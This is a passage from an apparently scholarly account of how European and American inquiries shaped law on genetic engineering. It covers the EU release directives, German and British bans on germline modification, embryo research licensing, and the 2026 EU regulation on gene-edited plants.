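For a field trial under Directive 90/220, the applicant had to send the national authority a technical dossier with a risk assessment and wait for written consent. The authority had 90 days to decide. Other member states received a summary and could comment, but could not veto the trial.

The directive regulated products for sale at Community level, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Requirements to Certain Polluting Plants and Transport Facilities* describes its central rules. A company applied in one country. If that country supported the application, it sent the dossier to the European Commission, which passed it to the other countries. If no government objected within 60 days, the first country gave its consent and the company could sell the product throughout the Community. If a government objected,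 the Commission could decide with the backing of a qualified majority of governments. After approval, a country could restrict a product only provisionally, and only if it had good reason to think the product dangerous.

In 1991 Denmark passed a new Act to implement both directives. Releasing genetically engineered organisms now required approval under the common procedure, and ministers could no longer start from a general ban. The bill also required approved laboratories for research and approved facilities for large-scale trials. Ministers could still examine each trial closely, and they continued to inform parliament.

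### What became of the European Parliament's demands

In February 1987 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on biotechnology, based on a report by the Dutch Socialist Phili Viehoff for its research committee. The report, whose title called for "an integrated policy", treated safety as one part of a programme that would also cover research, farming and the effects on poorer countries.

The two directives met Parliament's demand for common binding safety rules, but the Commission had announced in November 1986, before Parliament made the demand, that it would propose such rules. Parliament could not introduce legislation itself, and it had limited influence on the final texts. The governments had to ask for its opinion on the contained-use directive but could disregard it. Parliament had a second reading of the release directive, though the governments could overrule its amendments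 if they were unanimous.

The directives left out the broader programme. They dealt with harm to health and the environment and with trade between member states, but did not require authorities to consider whether a new crop would hurt farmers in poorer countries or add to Europe's food surpluses. Both directives also let each government decide whether to consult the public.

### The argument over process and product

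Unlike the American Coordinated Framework, both directives are process-based. They define a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or natural recombination, and they list the techniques that count as genetic modification.

The Community had several reasons for basing its rules on the technique. The preamble to the contained-use directive states that microorganisms can spread across borders, and that the nature and scale of the risks were not fully known, so authorities had to assess them case by case. Denmark already had a law based on the technique and Germany was preparing one, so a common market in biotechnology products needed a common definition. The division of responsibilities inside the Commission probably mattered as well, because its environment department led the work on release, while other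 departments handled the laws on drugs, food and pesticides.

A scientific disagreement lay behind the argument, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (1994) traces it back to the Enquete commission. On the "additive" view, a biologist who knows the host organism and the gene she is adding can work out the risk of the combination from the risks of its parts. It then makes sense for regulators to assess the host and the gene, since knowing which technique was used adds no further information. On the "synergistic" view, a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it, so the new organism may have properties that nobody could predict from the parts. This would justify examining every organism made with the technique, at least at first. The Enquete commission described the synergistic objection as hypothetical, but in 1986 Christensen wanted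 Danish regulators to check for this kind of unforeseen property.

He also argued that his bill would be easier to enforce than one based on risk, which would have required an assessment just to find out whether the law applied. His bill instead separated the new technique from methods that breeders and antibiotic manufacturers had used for years. It covered organisms that received foreign genetic material, but not those in which a biologist had only removed or rearranged genes. The minister could later move this line in either direction without a new Act.

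The opponents also had strong arguments. In 1986 experts of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found no scientific basis for special legislation on recombinant DNA. They recommended that industry handle low-risk engineered microbes much like ordinary ones. By January 1988 Christensen himself thought that the Danish Act also covered cases that could not cause environmental problems. The first application for a release under the Act was for a rapeseed plant made by fusing cells, and officials were wondering whether the plant was so similar to a conventionally bred one that the law should not apply.

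The directives had the same weakness as the NIH rules that had held up the ice-minus bacteria. They exempted organisms made by mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. A breeder could therefore produce a herbicide-tolerant plant by mutagenesis without applying for a release permit, while a competitor who inserted a known gene for the same trait had to apply. In the Danish beet debate, the Social Democrats accepted that the beet was safe to plant. They objected to its tolerance of weedkiller, a property of the product, but the law had brought the beet before parliament because of how the company made it.

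The two approaches differed less in practice than the argument suggests. Once an application arrived, European regulators looked at the host, the inserted gene and the place of release, much as American scientific advisers had recommended in 1987. The disagreement was mainly about who had to apply. There was little experience with outdoor releases in 1990, so requiring everyone to apply was a reasonable precaution. The case for requiring applications was already weak for well-known laboratory bacteria in closed tanks, because researchers had worked with them for more than a decade without a known injury.

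A broad rule of this kind is easier to defend if officials can relax it as they learn more. The Danish minister could exempt a technique by order. The Commission, helped by a committee of national officials, could update many technical details of the directives, but only new Community legislation could change the lists of techniques that decided which organisms the directives covered.

### How directly the inquiries led to law

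The Danish committee had the most direct effect. The environment ministry developed its bill from a draft in the committee's report, and the Act followed 13 months after the committee's last meeting. The law on production therefore counts as a measure enacted because of an inquiry, although the two companies' applications made it urgent. However, the ministry had written the draft itself, alongside the committee's discussions, and might have produced much the same text without a committee once Novo had applied.

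Parliament did not adopt the separate research law that the committee had proposed. The labour ministry used its existing powers to regulate laboratories, in an order that took effect in October 1987. This outcome is closest to absorption into guidelines, except that the order was binding. Parliament enacted the release ban on its own initiative, so the ban's later reversal does not count against the inquiry.

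In Britain, the early advisory group worked mainly through guidelines, backed by a legal duty to notify. The Royal Commission's central recommendation, a licence for releases, became law because the directive would have required it anyway. The Commission's report is more likely to have led to the public register, and probably also influenced the timing of the bill, which the government introduced before the directive was final.

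The European Parliament's report had the least direct effect. The binding safety rules it called for were enacted, but the Commission had already decided to propose them. The governments ignored the report's wider programme when they adopted the directives.

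## Human embryos and inherited changes

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act did not cover the use of genetic engineering on people. The Bundestag dealt with that subject in the Embryo Protection Act, which it passed seven months later. Britain also passed separate laws on releases and on embryos, and both received royal assent on 1 November 1990. No European directive required either country to pass rules on embryos, so it is easier to credit the inquiries for these rules than for those on laboratory safety or deliberate release.

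### Why body cells and the germline got different rules

In somatic gene therapy, doctors alter some of a patient's body cells. They might take out bone marrow cells, use a modified virus to carry a working gene into them, and return them to the patient. Unlike germline changes, these changes do not pass to the patient's children. In germline experiments on animals in the 1980s, researchers usually injected the new gene into a newly fertilised egg. As the egg divided, the gene could reach every cell of the animal, including its own eggs or sperm.

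Three members of a bioethics commission in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had also sat on the Enquete commission. The state commission accepted somatic therapy if the disease was serious, no other treatment existed and the expected benefit justified the risk (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, *Zweiter Bericht der interministeriellen Kommission zur Aufarbeitung von Fragen der Bioethik*, 1989). Doctors apply much the same conditions to any drastic new treatment.

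The commission rejected germline modification without exception, even to cure disease. It admitted that the method might one day treat disorders that somatic therapy could not reach, such as those affecting every cell or the brain, and might spare some couples an abortion. But it objected that a failed treatment could harm descendants, perhaps without anyone noticing until they were born. Doctors could develop the method only by using up human embryos in research, and others could then use it to breed people for chosen traits. The commission also thought that no one had the right to decide the genetic make-up of future generations. It considered these objections so fundamental that it refused to weigh them against the benefits.

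The objection that germline modification might fail dangerously weakens as the technique improves, so a legislature that bans it for this reason ought to reconsider the ban when that happens. The objection to deciding for future generations would apply even to a perfectly safe method.

### From Recommendation 934 to the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Community, and its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. The Assembly held a public hearing on genetic engineering in Copenhagen in May 1981 and issued its proposals in January 1982 as Recommendation 934, *Genetic engineering* (1982). It argued that the rights to life and dignity imply a right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially changed, and it wanted governments to include that right in the European Convention on Human Rights.

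The Assembly did not want the proposed right to impede gene therapy, and asked governments to list the serious diseases that doctors could treat this way. It also suggested that treatment without consent might be acceptable if a very serious disease was likely to pass to a person's children. The text did not distinguish somatic therapy from germline modification, so it seems to have left room for inherited changes that prevent disease.

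Governments were slow to act on the proposals. When a member of the British parliament asked in March 1982 whether the government would support them, a minister answered that they were still under consideration (Hansard (1982)). The member states never added the right to the human rights convention. In 1994 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe urged them to adopt a separate convention on bioethics without delay, and to start work on a protocol limiting the genetic manipulation of human beings.

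The limit went into the bioethics convention itself, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows interventions in the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore permits cancer treatment that happens to damage a patient's sperm, but prohibits deliberate inherited changes, even to cure a disease.

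The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe waited 15 years and got a stricter rule than it had asked for. In a 2015 motion, Assembly members traced its concern with the subject back to Recommendation 934. But by 1997 several countries had banned germline modification, and their laws are a more likely model for Article 13 than the recommendation, which made an exception for therapy. The convention also binds only the states that ratify it. Germany and Britain never signed, Germany mainly because it thought the convention gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to research, and Britain because it found the rules on embryo research too strict.

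### Germany makes it a crime

In 1984, shortly before the Bundestag set up the Enquete commission, the federal ministers of justice and research appointed a working group under Ernst Benda, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court. The group reported in November 1985. It considered gene transfer into the germline unacceptable, at least for the time being. It would have allowed embryo research that helped the embryo concerned or promised specific medical findings of great importance.

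The Enquete commission recommended a criminal ban on germline modification in January 1987. Müller-Neumann and colleagues list four more proposals for the same ban over the next three years, from Bavaria, the Rhineland-Palatinate commission, the SPD and a working group of the federal and state governments. The cabinet approved its own bill in July 1989. Everyone agreed on the ban, but for a time it looked as if the bill would not pass before the 1990 election.

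The trouble came from other parts of reproductive medicine. The federal parliament could make criminal law but needed a constitutional amendment to regulate artificial fertilisation more generally. The parties also disagreed about sperm donation and whether unmarried couples should have access to test-tube fertilisation. After the summer break of 1990, the governing parties left these questions out to save the rest of the bill. The Bundestag passed it on 24 October, and the law took effect on 1 January 1991.

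Under the Act, anyone who artificially alters the genes of a human germline cell can go to prison for up to five years. The Act also prohibits research on embryos, creating them for research, cloning and surrogate motherhood. It is stricter on embryo research than the Benda group advised. It gave no authority the power to grant exceptions, partly because a licensing system for reproductive medicine would have exceeded the federal parliament's constitutional powers at the time.

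The government justified the germline ban mainly by the danger of failed experiments, which it called indefensible given what was known at the time. That was an argument for a temporary ban, but the Act sets no date for reviewing the ban.

No court ruling or European obligation forced parliament to pass the Act, so the inquiries probably influenced it more than they influenced the Genetic Engineering Act. But crediting any one inquiry is much harder, because so many bodies proposed the same thing. Charo (1995), in *La Pénible Valse Hésitation*, notes that French observers saw the strictness of German commissions as a continuing response to the Nazi era. If they were right, that response might well have led Germany to ban germline modification without any commission.

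### Britain sets up a licensing authority

The first child conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider fertility treatment and embryo research. Its July 1984 report recommended a permanent authority, chaired by someone from outside medicine and science, to inspect and license clinics and research projects.

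The members could not agree on the moral status of the embryo, and several dissented from the recommendations on research. The majority proposed allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime after that. Around that time the first trace of the future body axis appears, and an embryo can usually no longer split into twins. The limit was also practical, because an inspector can check a date much more easily than a stage of development.

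In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill's opponents used up the time available for it. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists created a voluntary licensing body along the lines Warnock had proposed. The Commons voted again in April 1990 and supported embryo research by 364 to 193. By then researchers could point to five years of supervised work and to the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease.

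The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law six years after the report, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing in August 1991. The Act created the authority, set the 14-day limit and imposed the criminal penalties that Warnock had wanted, which is good evidence of the report's influence. The Act itself also prohibited the HFEA from licensing any treatment that altered the genes of a cell in an embryo, so Britain too had a ban on germline modification.

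### Why the American committee collapsed

In *Splicing Life*, the President's Commission did not recommend a ban. It thought the novelty of gene splicing should prompt careful thought but not automatically rule out its use. Besides inherited changes, it was concerned about attempts to enhance healthy people, because nobody can draw a clear line between enhancement and treatment. The Commission wanted a broadly based body, not dominated by scientists, to examine such questions in advance. It suggested several forms for this body, including a successor to itself.

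The report had its clearest effect at the NIH, which incorporated this recommendation into guidelines within three years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), the report led the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to set up a working group on the technical and ethical aspects of gene therapy. In 1985 the group published "Points to Consider" for researchers planning somatic trials, according to the National Academies' *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards*. The NIH committee said it would not consider proposals to modify the germline for the time being. The first approved gene therapy trial began in September 1990, with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune deficiency.

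Congress tried to create the successor body itself. In May 1985 it set up a Biomedical Ethics Board of 12 members of Congress, divided equally between the two chambers and the two parties. The board was to appoint 14 outsiders to a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which would first study human genetic engineering, research on fetuses, and food and water for dying patients.

Appointing the board took almost a year, and the board then took about two and a half years to fill the committee. Hostetler reported in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* that the board had filled the 12 expert seats but could not agree on the two for ordinary citizens, because its members were divided over abortion. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its legal term was due to end. Congress let it continue, and it met again in February 1989. That spring Alexander Capron, who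 had run the staff of the President's Commission and now sat on the committee, still thought it was "poised" to begin its work (Capron (1989), in *Bioethics on the Congressional Agenda*).

Soon afterwards the board's senators, split between opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights, deadlocked over the choice of a chairman. Congress cut the committee's proposed budget and made the money conditional on filling all the posts. The committee expired in September 1989 without issuing a report.

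Abortion was the immediate cause of the collapse, which Charo describes as part of a wider paralysis in American bioethics, in which the same dispute also held up research on fetal tissue. But such a dispute could easily stop everything because the board had equal numbers from each party, had no way to break a tie, and had to agree on the committee's members before the committee could study anything. The Warnock committee was also divided over embryos, but its members were already in place, so the majority could publish its advice and the others could dissent. Human genetic engineering did not split the American board, but work on it suffered because Congress had assigned it to the same committee as fetal research.

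### How bans and licensing coped with new techniques

| Inquiry | Main advice | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Assembly, 1982 | A right to unaltered genes, with an exception for therapy | Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, 1997 | 15 years |
| Benda group, 1985 | No germline modification for the time being | Embryo Protection Act, 1990 | 5 years |
| Enquete commission, 1987 | Criminal ban on germline modification | Embryo Protection Act, 1990 | Nearly 4 years |
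| Warnock committee, 1984 | Licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1990 | 6 years |
| President's Commission, 1982 | Review by a broadly based body | NIH guidance on gene therapy, 1985; committee of Congress, expired 1989 | 3 years for the guidance |

Mitochondrial donation was a hard case for all these systems. Mitochondria supply the cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mother. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To avoid this, doctors move the main chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or just after fertilisation. The child inherits a tiny share of its DNA from the donor, and a girl can pass it on to her own children.

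In 2008 the British parliament made it a crime to implant an embryo with altered DNA, but allowed ministers to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA then organised expert reviews of the technique and a public consultation. Some members of the Council of Europe's Assembly signed a declaration severely criticising the British plans, according to MercatorNet's *International opposition grows to UK's three-parent embryos*. The Commons approved the exception in February 2015 by 382 to 128. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decided each patient's case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight children had been born using the technique. Most had little or no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA, but it will take years to learn how they develop.

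American regulators had also begun to examine mitochondrial donation, and the FDA held a public meeting on it in February 2014. In December 2015 Congress added a rider, or extra clause, to the federal budget. The rider forbids the FDA to consider applications for trials involving embryos with inherited genetic changes. Spivak and colleagues write that new gene-editing tools prompted the rider, but that it also undermined the FDA's work on mitochondrial disease. They complain that Congress cut short a national discussion that had just started.

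Two months later, a National Academies panel concluded that trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical if doctors at first used only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. The FDA could have made this a condition of approval, but the rider barred it from accepting applications. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced a birth using the technique after transferring the embryo in Mexico. The ban had not stopped an American doctor from using the technique, and it left the FDA without data from a proper trial.

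Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Germany's ban also covered testing embryos for inherited disease before implantation, which does not alter genes and was barely possible when parliament wrote the Act. A Berlin doctor eventually reported himself to the authorities to find out. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that he had committed no crime. The next year parliament banned the tests in principle but created what was in effect a small licensing system, which allowed them for serious hereditary diseases if an ethics committee approved.

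A licensing system can also fail if nobody can grant the licence. American regulations once required a national ethics board to review research on test-tube fertilisation before the government could fund it. The government dissolved the board in 1980 but kept the requirement, which created a funding ban that Congress had never voted for. The Office of Technology Assessment found that researchers held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew no board existed to review them. Britain avoided this problem by establishing the HFEA in statute and letting it charge clinics for licences.

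The best argument for a firm ban is an experiment in China. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of a father with HIV, and his own data suggested that the girls' cells did not all carry the same edits. The inquiries of the 1980s had warned that descendants could inherit failed changes, and the experiment made that danger real.

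Chinese guidelines had prohibited such pregnancies since 2003 but set no specific penalty. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. Germany and Britain already had criminal penalties for what he did. A year before the births, the Council of Europe's Assembly had called on its 47 member states to forbid pregnancies from genetically modified embryos, sperm or eggs, as the campaign group Alliance VITA reported. *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (De Sutter, 2017), the report behind that call, also recommended a broad public debate and a common legal framework.

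A clear ban was enough for gene-edited babies, and an expert authority would have had little to add. Licensing worked better for mitochondrial donation because the HFEA could gather evidence about one disease and one method and then supervise the clinic. The British system did well in both cases because it combined a criminal ban with a narrow exception that Parliament itself had to approve. People who object to any inherited change will not count this as a success, because in their view the 1990 ban lasted only until someone wanted to use the technique.

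### The law in 2026

Somatic gene therapy is now a regulated branch of medicine. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment that uses CRISPR to edit the blood-forming cells of patients with sickle cell disease. No major country permits doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo.

In Britain, mitochondrial donation remains the only exception to the ban on implanting altered embryos. Scientists may edit embryos for research with a licence from the HFEA, which first granted one in 2016, but they still may not grow them beyond 14 days. Germany still prohibits both germline modification and embryo research. Article 13 binds around 30 European states, and a Council of Europe committee that reviewed it in 2022 saw no grounds for changing it. European Union law also forbids clinical trials of gene therapy that would alter a participant's germline. In 2021, China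 made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The United States has no federal law that makes germline modification a crime. It relies on the rider, which lapses unless Congress renews it with the budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks, and Congress renewed it again for the 2026 fiscal year.

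## How the laws were revised once they were in force

Germany's ban on germline modification affected almost nobody when it took effect, because no doctor was ready to attempt it. The Genetic Engineering Act, however, affected laboratories all over the country from its first day. They had to register, fill in forms and wait, even though much of their work fell into safety level 1, which the Act defined as free of risk. In November 1992, little more than two years after the Act took effect, the Bundestag told the government to loosen it.

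### Forms, blood samples and a three-month wait

The Bundestag's research and health committees questioned 22 witnesses about the Act in February 1992. The research committee reported that scientists and companies complained most about paperwork. Anyone opening a new level 1 research laboratory had to register it and wait three months before starting work. Hoechst's witness wanted to cut the forms for research to between five and seven pages. He also objected to storing blood from staff at the two lowest safety levels, and predicted that files and samples would pile up until nobody could afford to keep them. The university rectors' representative said that universities often could not find a biological safety officer who wasn't also running a project.

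Some of the trouble arose because the states, which enforced the Act, interpreted it differently, for example on how to treat waste water from level 1 work. Winnacker, who had sat on the Enquete commission, objected to Parliament's decision to make operators liable without fault even for level 1 work, which he said went against the commission's advice.

Critics of the technology thought the Act was too weak. Beatrix Tappeser of the Öko-Institut wanted it to cover all laboratory work that combined DNA sequences, even outside a living cell. The lawyer Gert Winter wanted the public to have a say in permits for research facilities at level 2 or above.

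Two industry witnesses, Rudolf Werner of the drug company Karl Thomae and Horst-Dieter Schlumberger of the chemical industry's association, said expressly that they saw no need to amend the Act for the time being. Werner still wanted shorter applications and an immediate start for level 1 work, and Schlumberger wanted every state to enforce the law in the same way. Schlumberger also thought the government could settle the exchange of organisms with foreign laboratories without amending the Act. Both men may have preferred a law they had learned to work with to reopening it in parliament.

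The research committee voted on 4 November 1992. Its majority, from the CDU/CSU and the FDP, asked the government for a bill that would:

- replace registration and the three-month wait for new level 1 research laboratories with a simple notice to the authority;
- require only registration, not a permit, for level 2 research facilities;
- let researchers at levels 1 and 2 keep their records in ordinary laboratory notebooks;
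- stop using ten litres of culture as the limit for what counted as research;
- free the international exchange of organisms for research from permits.

The SPD and the member from the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, voted against the recommendation. Catenhusen, the SPD member who had chaired the Enquete commission, signed it because he now chaired this committee.

The parties were closer than the vote suggests. By then hardly anyone in the two largest parties defended the original procedure for level 1 research, and the SPD's rival motion would also have dropped the three-month wait and the ten-litre limit. In return, the SPD wanted more openness, including a public register of permits from level 2 upwards and a duty to inform works councils. It also wanted the Act to ban military research and to stop authorities from accepting harm from a release because the release had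 a good purpose. The majority rejected the motion.

### What parliament changed in 1993

The governing parties introduced their bill in June 1993. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (1993), they argued that the authorities had handled about 850 applications in two and a half years and that nobody knew of any damage from genetic engineering. The table shows the main changes.

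| Subject | Act of 1990 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| New level 1 research facility | Registration and a three-month wait | Registration, with a decision normally within one month |
| New level 1 commercial facility | Permit, with a public hearing in some cases | Registration, no hearing |
| New level 2 research facility | Permit, normally within three months | Permit within one month if experts had already classified similar work |
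| New level 2 commercial facility | Permit with a public hearing | Permit, with a hearing only where emissions law would require one |
| Objections to a release | In writing and at an oral hearing | In writing only |

The bill also made clear that the Act did not apply to the direct use of engineered organisms on people, as in somatic gene therapy. The Central Commission for Biological Safety no longer had to give an opinion on every level 1 facility, though a state authority could still ask for one.

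Parliament had asked for a simple notice, but the European directive on contained use still imposed a 90-day wait unless the authority agreed to an earlier start. The drafters therefore kept registration but required the authorities to decide within a month. They also pointed out that amending the Act could not resolve complaints about its enforcement or the ordinances under it. European law also required some changes, because the European Commission had told Germany that its rules departed from the two directives on 14 points.

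The SPD objected mainly to the loss of public hearings. Voigt (1993), in *Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit*, records the party's argument that people would accept genetic engineering only if they could see what was happening. The party also opposed adding promotion of the technology's economic possibilities to the Act's purposes. The governing parties replied that citizens could still object to a release in writing, and that authorities would be unable to hold oral hearings for the growing number of applications. In the health committee, one SPD member voted against the bill and the others abstained.

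The SPD had more success on biological weapons. The majority amended the conditions for a permit to mention the existing weapons bans, because so few people knew that the bans existed.

A mediation committee of the two chambers made the last changes. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung des Ausschusses nach Artikel 77 des Grundgesetzes* (1993) shows that the committee removed a clause that would have let one authority decide on all the permits a registered facility needed. Each authority still made its own decision but had to do so within three months. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bekanntmachung der Neufassung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (1993), the official text, gives 22 December 1993 as the date the amended Act took effect.

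### Reports on experience

The 1992 resolution also told the government to report on the Act every three years, starting in June 1993. These reports were to cover problems in applying the law, gaps in it, and the rules and practice in four other European countries, the United States and Japan.

The government delivered its first report at the end of 1996. It again found no known harm to people or the environment, according to an SPD motion in the Bundestag in March 1997. Eight committees received the report, and the last did not discuss it until March 1999, according to the federal government's second report (Bundesregierung, 2001). Parliament then changed the reporting interval to five years and dropped the fixed list of countries.

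Three years was probably too short an interval for a parliament that needed more than two years to discuss a report. The interval was also easy to extend because the duty to report rested on a resolution rather than on the Act. Austria required a report every three years in its own Genetic Engineering Act of 1994, and the Gentechnikkommission, the advisory body responsible, has since reached its ninth report.

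### Did the law drive research and investment abroad?

In 1992 the research committee's majority gave the loss of research and investment as its main reason for changing the Act. It wrote that companies were moving research and production abroad, that German scientists were following them, and that foreign scientists no longer wanted to come. It added that companies were increasingly refusing joint projects with German institutes.

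Almost all of this evidence was testimony. The committee's report does not count the projects that had left, name the plants that companies had built elsewhere or compare research spending before and after 1990. Its most specific claim was that no large foreign company had yet invested in genetic engineering in Germany, although some had in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. The people who said the law was holding them back also stood to gain from a looser one. They could still have been right, since they were the ones choosing where to build, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to look for other evidence.

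The committee itself named other causes, including wages, social contributions, environmental requirements and taxes. The Act was also less than two years old when the witnesses spoke, and companies plan drug factories over a much longer period. So decisions to build abroad probably had more to do with the years before the Act, when public hearings and then the Hoechst ruling held up permits.

The comparison with neighbouring countries is also evidence against blaming the law's basic design. France, Belgium and the Netherlands were subject to the same directives, so if foreign companies preferred them, the cause was more likely something particular to Germany, such as stricter enforcement, higher costs or public hostility. The Bundestag's technology assessment office studied foreign practice after the 1992 hearing, and its interim findings contributed to the amendment. The office could draw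 some lessons for Germany, but the Bundestag noted that differences in political and administrative systems made parts of the comparison impossible.

Better figures exist for the years after the amendment. The government's second report cites the consultancy Ernst & Young, which counted about 460 German companies with substantial business in modern biotechnology in 1997 and 709 in 1999. Many of these companies did not use genetic engineering. By 2000 about 100,000 jobs depended directly or indirectly on biotechnology, more than twice as many as at the start of the period the report covered. The government warned that employment estimates differed widely and left out jobs that the new products had displaced. Earlier job figures were just as disputed. In a question the government answered in January 1997, members of the Bundestag complained that research institutes' estimates flatly contradicted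 the research ministry's.

The looser law may not explain this growth, since the number of biotechnology companies almost doubled across Europe between 1996 and 1999, including in countries other than Germany. The German government was also spending heavily. According to the Bundesregierung's *Wirtschaftliche Aussichten der Gentechnik*, an answer to Green deputies, the government wanted to make Germany Europe's leader in the field by 2000 and had set aside an extra 200 million marks for human genome research and gene therapy.

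The Act clearly delayed researchers, and three months could be a serious delay for a small university group. The claim that it drove an industry out of the country is much weaker, because nobody at the hearing separated the Act's effects from those of the years without such a law, and the later boom does not separate them either.

### Europe loosens the laboratory and tightens the field

The Community revised its directives in different directions. In October 1998 it rewrote the one on contained use. Four risk classes replaced the old split into two groups of microorganisms and two scales of work, which removed the ten-litre guideline that German researchers had complained about. For the lowest class, a user had to notify the authority before first using a building but no longer had to wait for an answer.

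Germany wrote this into national law through a second amendment of its Act in 2002. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* predicted that the simpler procedures would reduce users' costs. In 2008, parliament finally replaced the registration of level 1 facilities with the simple notice its research committee had wanted in 1992.

The directive on deliberate release became stricter. A new version in March 2001 limited product approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor their products after sale and assess indirect and delayed effects on the environment. It also required governments to consult the public about field trials, a step the 1990 directive had left optional.

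Approvals of new engineered crops stopped after October 1998, while the governments were negotiating this text. An application that drew an objection needed a qualified majority of governments to pass, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the Community had rules for labelling such products and tracing them through the food chain. No Community law provided for this halt, which lasted longer than the five-year moratorium on releasing engineered microbes that the Bundestag had refused in 1989.

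The European Union adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and approved an engineered sweet maize for import in May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. Member governments still disagreed under the new rules, and in 2015 the EU allowed each of them to ban the growing of approved crops on its own territory for reasons such as farming policy. Seventeen countries did so, including Denmark and Germany. This gave Denmark back part of the power it had given up to comply with the 1990 directive.

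### Gene editing meets an old exemption

The 2001 release directive kept the old exemption for mutagenesis, the use of chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. Then gene-editing tools such as CRISPR allowed biologists to change a single chosen letter of DNA. A plant edited this way may contain no foreign DNA and may carry a mutation that could have arisen by chance. French farming and environmental groups went to court over whether such plants were exempt too.

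On 25 July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms were not exempt from the European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms. It limited the exemption to methods with a long record of safe use, which excluded those that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted. The same mutation therefore needed a permit if it came from CRISPR but not if it came from radiation.

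The ruling was also hard for inspectors to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they cannot tell whether a small mutation came from an editing tool, radiation or nature. In 2019 the governments asked the European Commission for a study. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the existing law was not fit for regulating some of these plants, and it proposed a new regulation in 2023.

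On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved the final text of the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). The text covers mutations at chosen places in a plant's DNA and the insertion of genetic material from plants that breeders could have crossed it with anyway. It divides the resulting plants into two categories.

Category 1 is for plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its genetic changes. The limit on the total number is higher for plants with more copies of the genome in each cell, such as bread wheat. Once an authority has confirmed that a plant qualifies, the genetic engineering rules no longer apply to it. All other plants made with these techniques fall into Category 2 and still need a risk assessment and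 approval.

Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. The Danish Social Democrats had worried about weedkiller tolerance in the 1989 sugar beet debate. The regulation's drafters shared that concern and conceded that tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet weedkiller-tolerant plants made by conventional mutagenesis remain exempt, so the rule addresses the problem only in plants made with newer techniques.

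In a press release reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the European Parliament called the reform a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them. This is only partly right, because although the limits for category 1 concern the finished plant, only plants made with certain techniques can qualify. A plant with a gene from an unrelated species stays under the old law even if the gene is harmless.

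Opponents think the limits are too generous. Jutta Jaksche of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations told Ingredients Network that the Commission was weakening risk assessment. She cited a study in which Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation found the proposed criteria scientifically untenable and warned of considerable risks. A small mutation can have a large effect, so counting changes does not measure danger. But the same is true of mutations from conventional breeding, which European law does not assess in this way. The agency's argument therefore supports examining new traits in all crops at least as strongly as it supports singling out edited ones.

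The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*), but most of it does not apply yet. GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* gives 17 July 2028 as the starting date. In late 2026, an edited plant therefore still needs the same approval as any other genetically modified crop. The European Commission has published a non-binding plan for the preparations.

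### Why some rules were easier to change

Technical details were the easiest to change where legislators had delegated them, as the German Act did by letting the government set them by ordinance. On 28 April 2008, four weeks after parliament amended the Act again, the government used this power to issue the *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung gentechnikrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2008).

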